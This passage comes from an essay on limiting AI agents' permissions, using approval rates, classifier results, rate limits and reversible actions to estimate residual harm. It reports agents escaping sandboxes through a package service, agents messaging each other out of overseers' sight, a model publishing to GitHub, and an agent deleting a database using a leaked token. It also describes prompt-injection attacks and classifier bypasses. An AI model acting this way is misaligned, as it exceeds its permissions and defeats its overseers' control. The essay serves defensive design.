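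The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to care because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that an approval step catches most failures.

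The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those (about 5%). Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic studied sessions from ordinary use, but only those that its safety systems had flagged as suspicious. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

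Clearer and less frequent requests seem to help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them. People who were asked to approve each action, described in plain language, blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones. That is much better than 13.6%, but they saw only 18 requests, and they may have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance.

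Other participants first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. A "never" rule set in advance is therefore much more reliable than a question at the time for actions that an agent should never take.

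Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read plans. A developer could ask users to approve a plan that lists every irreversible step, then block any irreversible step that isn't on the list.

### Five kinds of restriction

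Each restriction lowers one term of the formula. The table applies them one at a time to the database example. The shares for human approval and automated review come from Anthropic's experiment, and the rest are invented.

| Restriction | Term it lowers | Residual harm a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Up to $1 million |
| Removing the affordance | Uses | $0 |
| Human approval that catches 13.6% of failures | Share of harm that remains | Up to $864,000 |
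| Automated review that catches 89% | Share of harm that remains | Up to $110,000 |
| A rate limit of 100 deletions a day | Uses | Up to $10,000 |
| A limit on size, so that a failure costs at most $10,000 | Harm per failure | Up to $100,000 |
| A one-hour delay, with a monitor that catches 60% | Share of harm that remains | Up to $400,000 |
| A substitute that lets people undo 99% of the harm | Share of harm that remains | Up to $10,000 |

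Removal works only if the agent has no other route to the same action. An agent without a delete button can still delete the database if it can read a file containing an access token, as happened at PocketOS. A developer can count the uses as zero only if the agent's access to the token is removed as well.

Rate and spending limits cap the damage an agent can do even if the tests were misleading. With a limit of 100 deletions a day, the agent can do at most $10 million of damage a day even if every deletion is a mistake. Without the limit, it could do $1 billion. A spending limit caps the losses from an agent that buys things, provided the limit applies to the daily total as well as to each purchase.

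Delaying an action helps only if a monitor or a person checks it during the wait. Replacing the action with a reversible one is often better, because the agent can keep working while people check what it did. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests letting agents take tentative actions that software reverses if someone later denies permission. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents in such a set-up, where software undoes any command the approver blocks. Software can undo changes inside a computer that the developer controls, but it can't recall an email or a payment. For those, the substitute has to be a draft or a payment that stays pending for a day.

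Combining restrictions can reduce harm further. If people can undo 99% of the harm from deletions and automated review catches 89% of failures, the remaining harm falls to about $1,100 a day. This assumes that the failures the reviewer misses are as easy to notice and undo as the others.

### The cost to useful work

Every restriction stops or slows some harmless actions, and sometimes the lost work is worth more than the harm prevented. Suppose a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends ten seconds on each approval. Approving a million edits a day would take 2,778 hours and cost about $167,000, but would prevent at most $1,000 of harm. Approving 10,000 deletions would cost about $1,700, and reviewers who caught only 13.6% of failures could still prevent up to $136,000 of harm.

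The developer should restrict the few actions whose possible harm is large compared with the cost of checking them. Carefully reviewing each deletion for two minutes would cost $20,000 a day, but this would still be worthwhile if it raised the share of harmful deletions caught to 90%.

There is some evidence of how much approval requests slow work down. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Business customers who use the mode also complete about 25% more proposed code changes, though teams that chose it may have been more productive anyway.

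Too many interruptions can also make an agent less safe, because users turn the checks off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff let an agent run any command beginning with "python", which lets it do almost anything.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes from this that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action. For reversible work, watching and stepping in may well be the better use of a person's attention. But it would not have saved a database that was deleted in nine seconds. Anthropic still recommends that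 people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Whether upper bounds forbid too much

With only a few thousand tests, the upper bound makes almost any action look dangerous if its failures would cause serious harm. A developer who disallowed every action with high residual harm might end up with an agent that could do little except read.

If every affordance has passed the same number of tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking then depends on the number of uses, the harm per failure and the share that people can undo, all of which a developer can estimate without knowing the failure rate.

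To decide whether to permit an action at all, the developer can calculate the expected harm twice, once with the upper bound on the failure rate and once with a best estimate. Suppose the agent's deletions save the company $50,000 a day in staff time. If the best estimate of the failure rate is one in 100,000, the expected harm is $10,000 a day, and permitting deletions looks worthwhile. At the upper bound of one in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 million a day, which is more than the deletions save.

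When the two answers disagree, more testing is worth paying for. If T is the most harm the developer will tolerate in a day, the number of clean tests it needs is

n = 3 × uses × harm per failure × share of harm that remains / T.

Reducing the residual harm of deletions to $50,000 a day takes 60,000 clean tests. File editing needs no further tests, because allowing it is the better choice under both calculations.

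An upper bound can also be too low if the tests were unlike real use or the grader missed failures. Limits and reversible substitutes are valuable partly because they protect against this too.

### Affordances that are safe only apart

Applying the formula to one affordance at a time misses harm that requires two or three together. An agent that reads private email can't leak it without a way to send messages. If the agent also reads messages from strangers, one of them may contain hidden instructions to forward the inbox, an attack called prompt injection.

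Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by asking a person to check each draft before sending it.

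The grouping matters because nobody can test every combination. Twenty affordances make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. However, Meta designed the rule to address prompt injection and says it isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that can access and change a live database has only two of the properties, but it can still delete the database by accident.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a sandbox, which shows how allowing an action that seems safe can make others possible. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. It gave the models no direct internet access but let them install software through an internal package service. Agents found weaknesses in that service and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, so agents that were supposed to work separately shared what they had found.

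A developer who had rated "installing packages" as low-risk would have been right about ordinary installations but would have overlooked what the agent could do by misusing the package service. For a capable agent, the harm per failure should therefore include the harm from anything the permitted action might let it reach.

OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, which the original tests had left out. The company now also requires staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule can't prevent damage that becomes permanent in seconds.

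OpenAI (2026) deactivated the internal prototype involved and accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It also paused some training of its newest models. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

### When to lift a restriction

Developers should lift a restriction once the residual harm without it falls below the level they will tolerate. More clean tests can bring it below that level, as can changing another term in the harm estimate, such as the share of harm that people can undo. For example, allowing deletions at a residual harm of $1,000 a day requires 3 million clean tests if deletion is final, but 30,000 if people can undo 99% of the harm.

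Restricting an agent's actions also gives the developer a way to test it. Software can hold each deletion the agent requests until a reviewer has labelled it as a failure or not. At 10,000 requests a day, collecting 30,000 trials without a failure takes three days if the reviewer misses nothing. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of failures, getting equally strong evidence takes 22 days. The developer can measure what share of failures the reviewer catches by planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did.

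The developer can then raise a rate limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. It should restore the restriction after a serious failure, and test again when it changes the model or gives the agent new tools. Restoring a restriction requires permissions that someone can revoke. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke a permission they had granted, though most of the five commercial agents it examined did.

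The clearest real case is OpenAI's withdrawal of its internal model for very long tasks, which had evaded its sandbox to publish on GitHub. OpenAI paused staff access some weeks before it disclosed the withdrawal on 20 July 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that no law required the pause, and that the company appears to have disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. One employee described the model as "well loved" and said taking it down had slowed the company's own work.

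Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which it had been bad at. It also let users see more of what the model was doing. Its new monitor missed some of the replayed failures, but the company judged these minor enough to accept. OpenAI published no upper bound on the failure rate and no threshold for restoring access, so outsiders can't check whether the evidence was sufficient.

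In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi argues that a developer who keeps patching individual incidents without fixing the underlying problem is "sitting on a time bomb". A model that passes tests built from its own past failures may have learned to avoid only those failures, so the developer needs to test each fix on cases that weren't used to develop it.

Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past Claude Code's classifier. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended to new attacks, although Apollo had designed both sets.

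Some restrictions will have to stay. If an agent could take an action only once a day, but a single failure would cost $1 billion and be irreversible, it would still take 3 million tests without a failure to show that the expected harm was no more than $1,000 a day. Each test would also have to closely resemble the real situation. The developer would do better to look for a version of the action that someone can stop or reverse.
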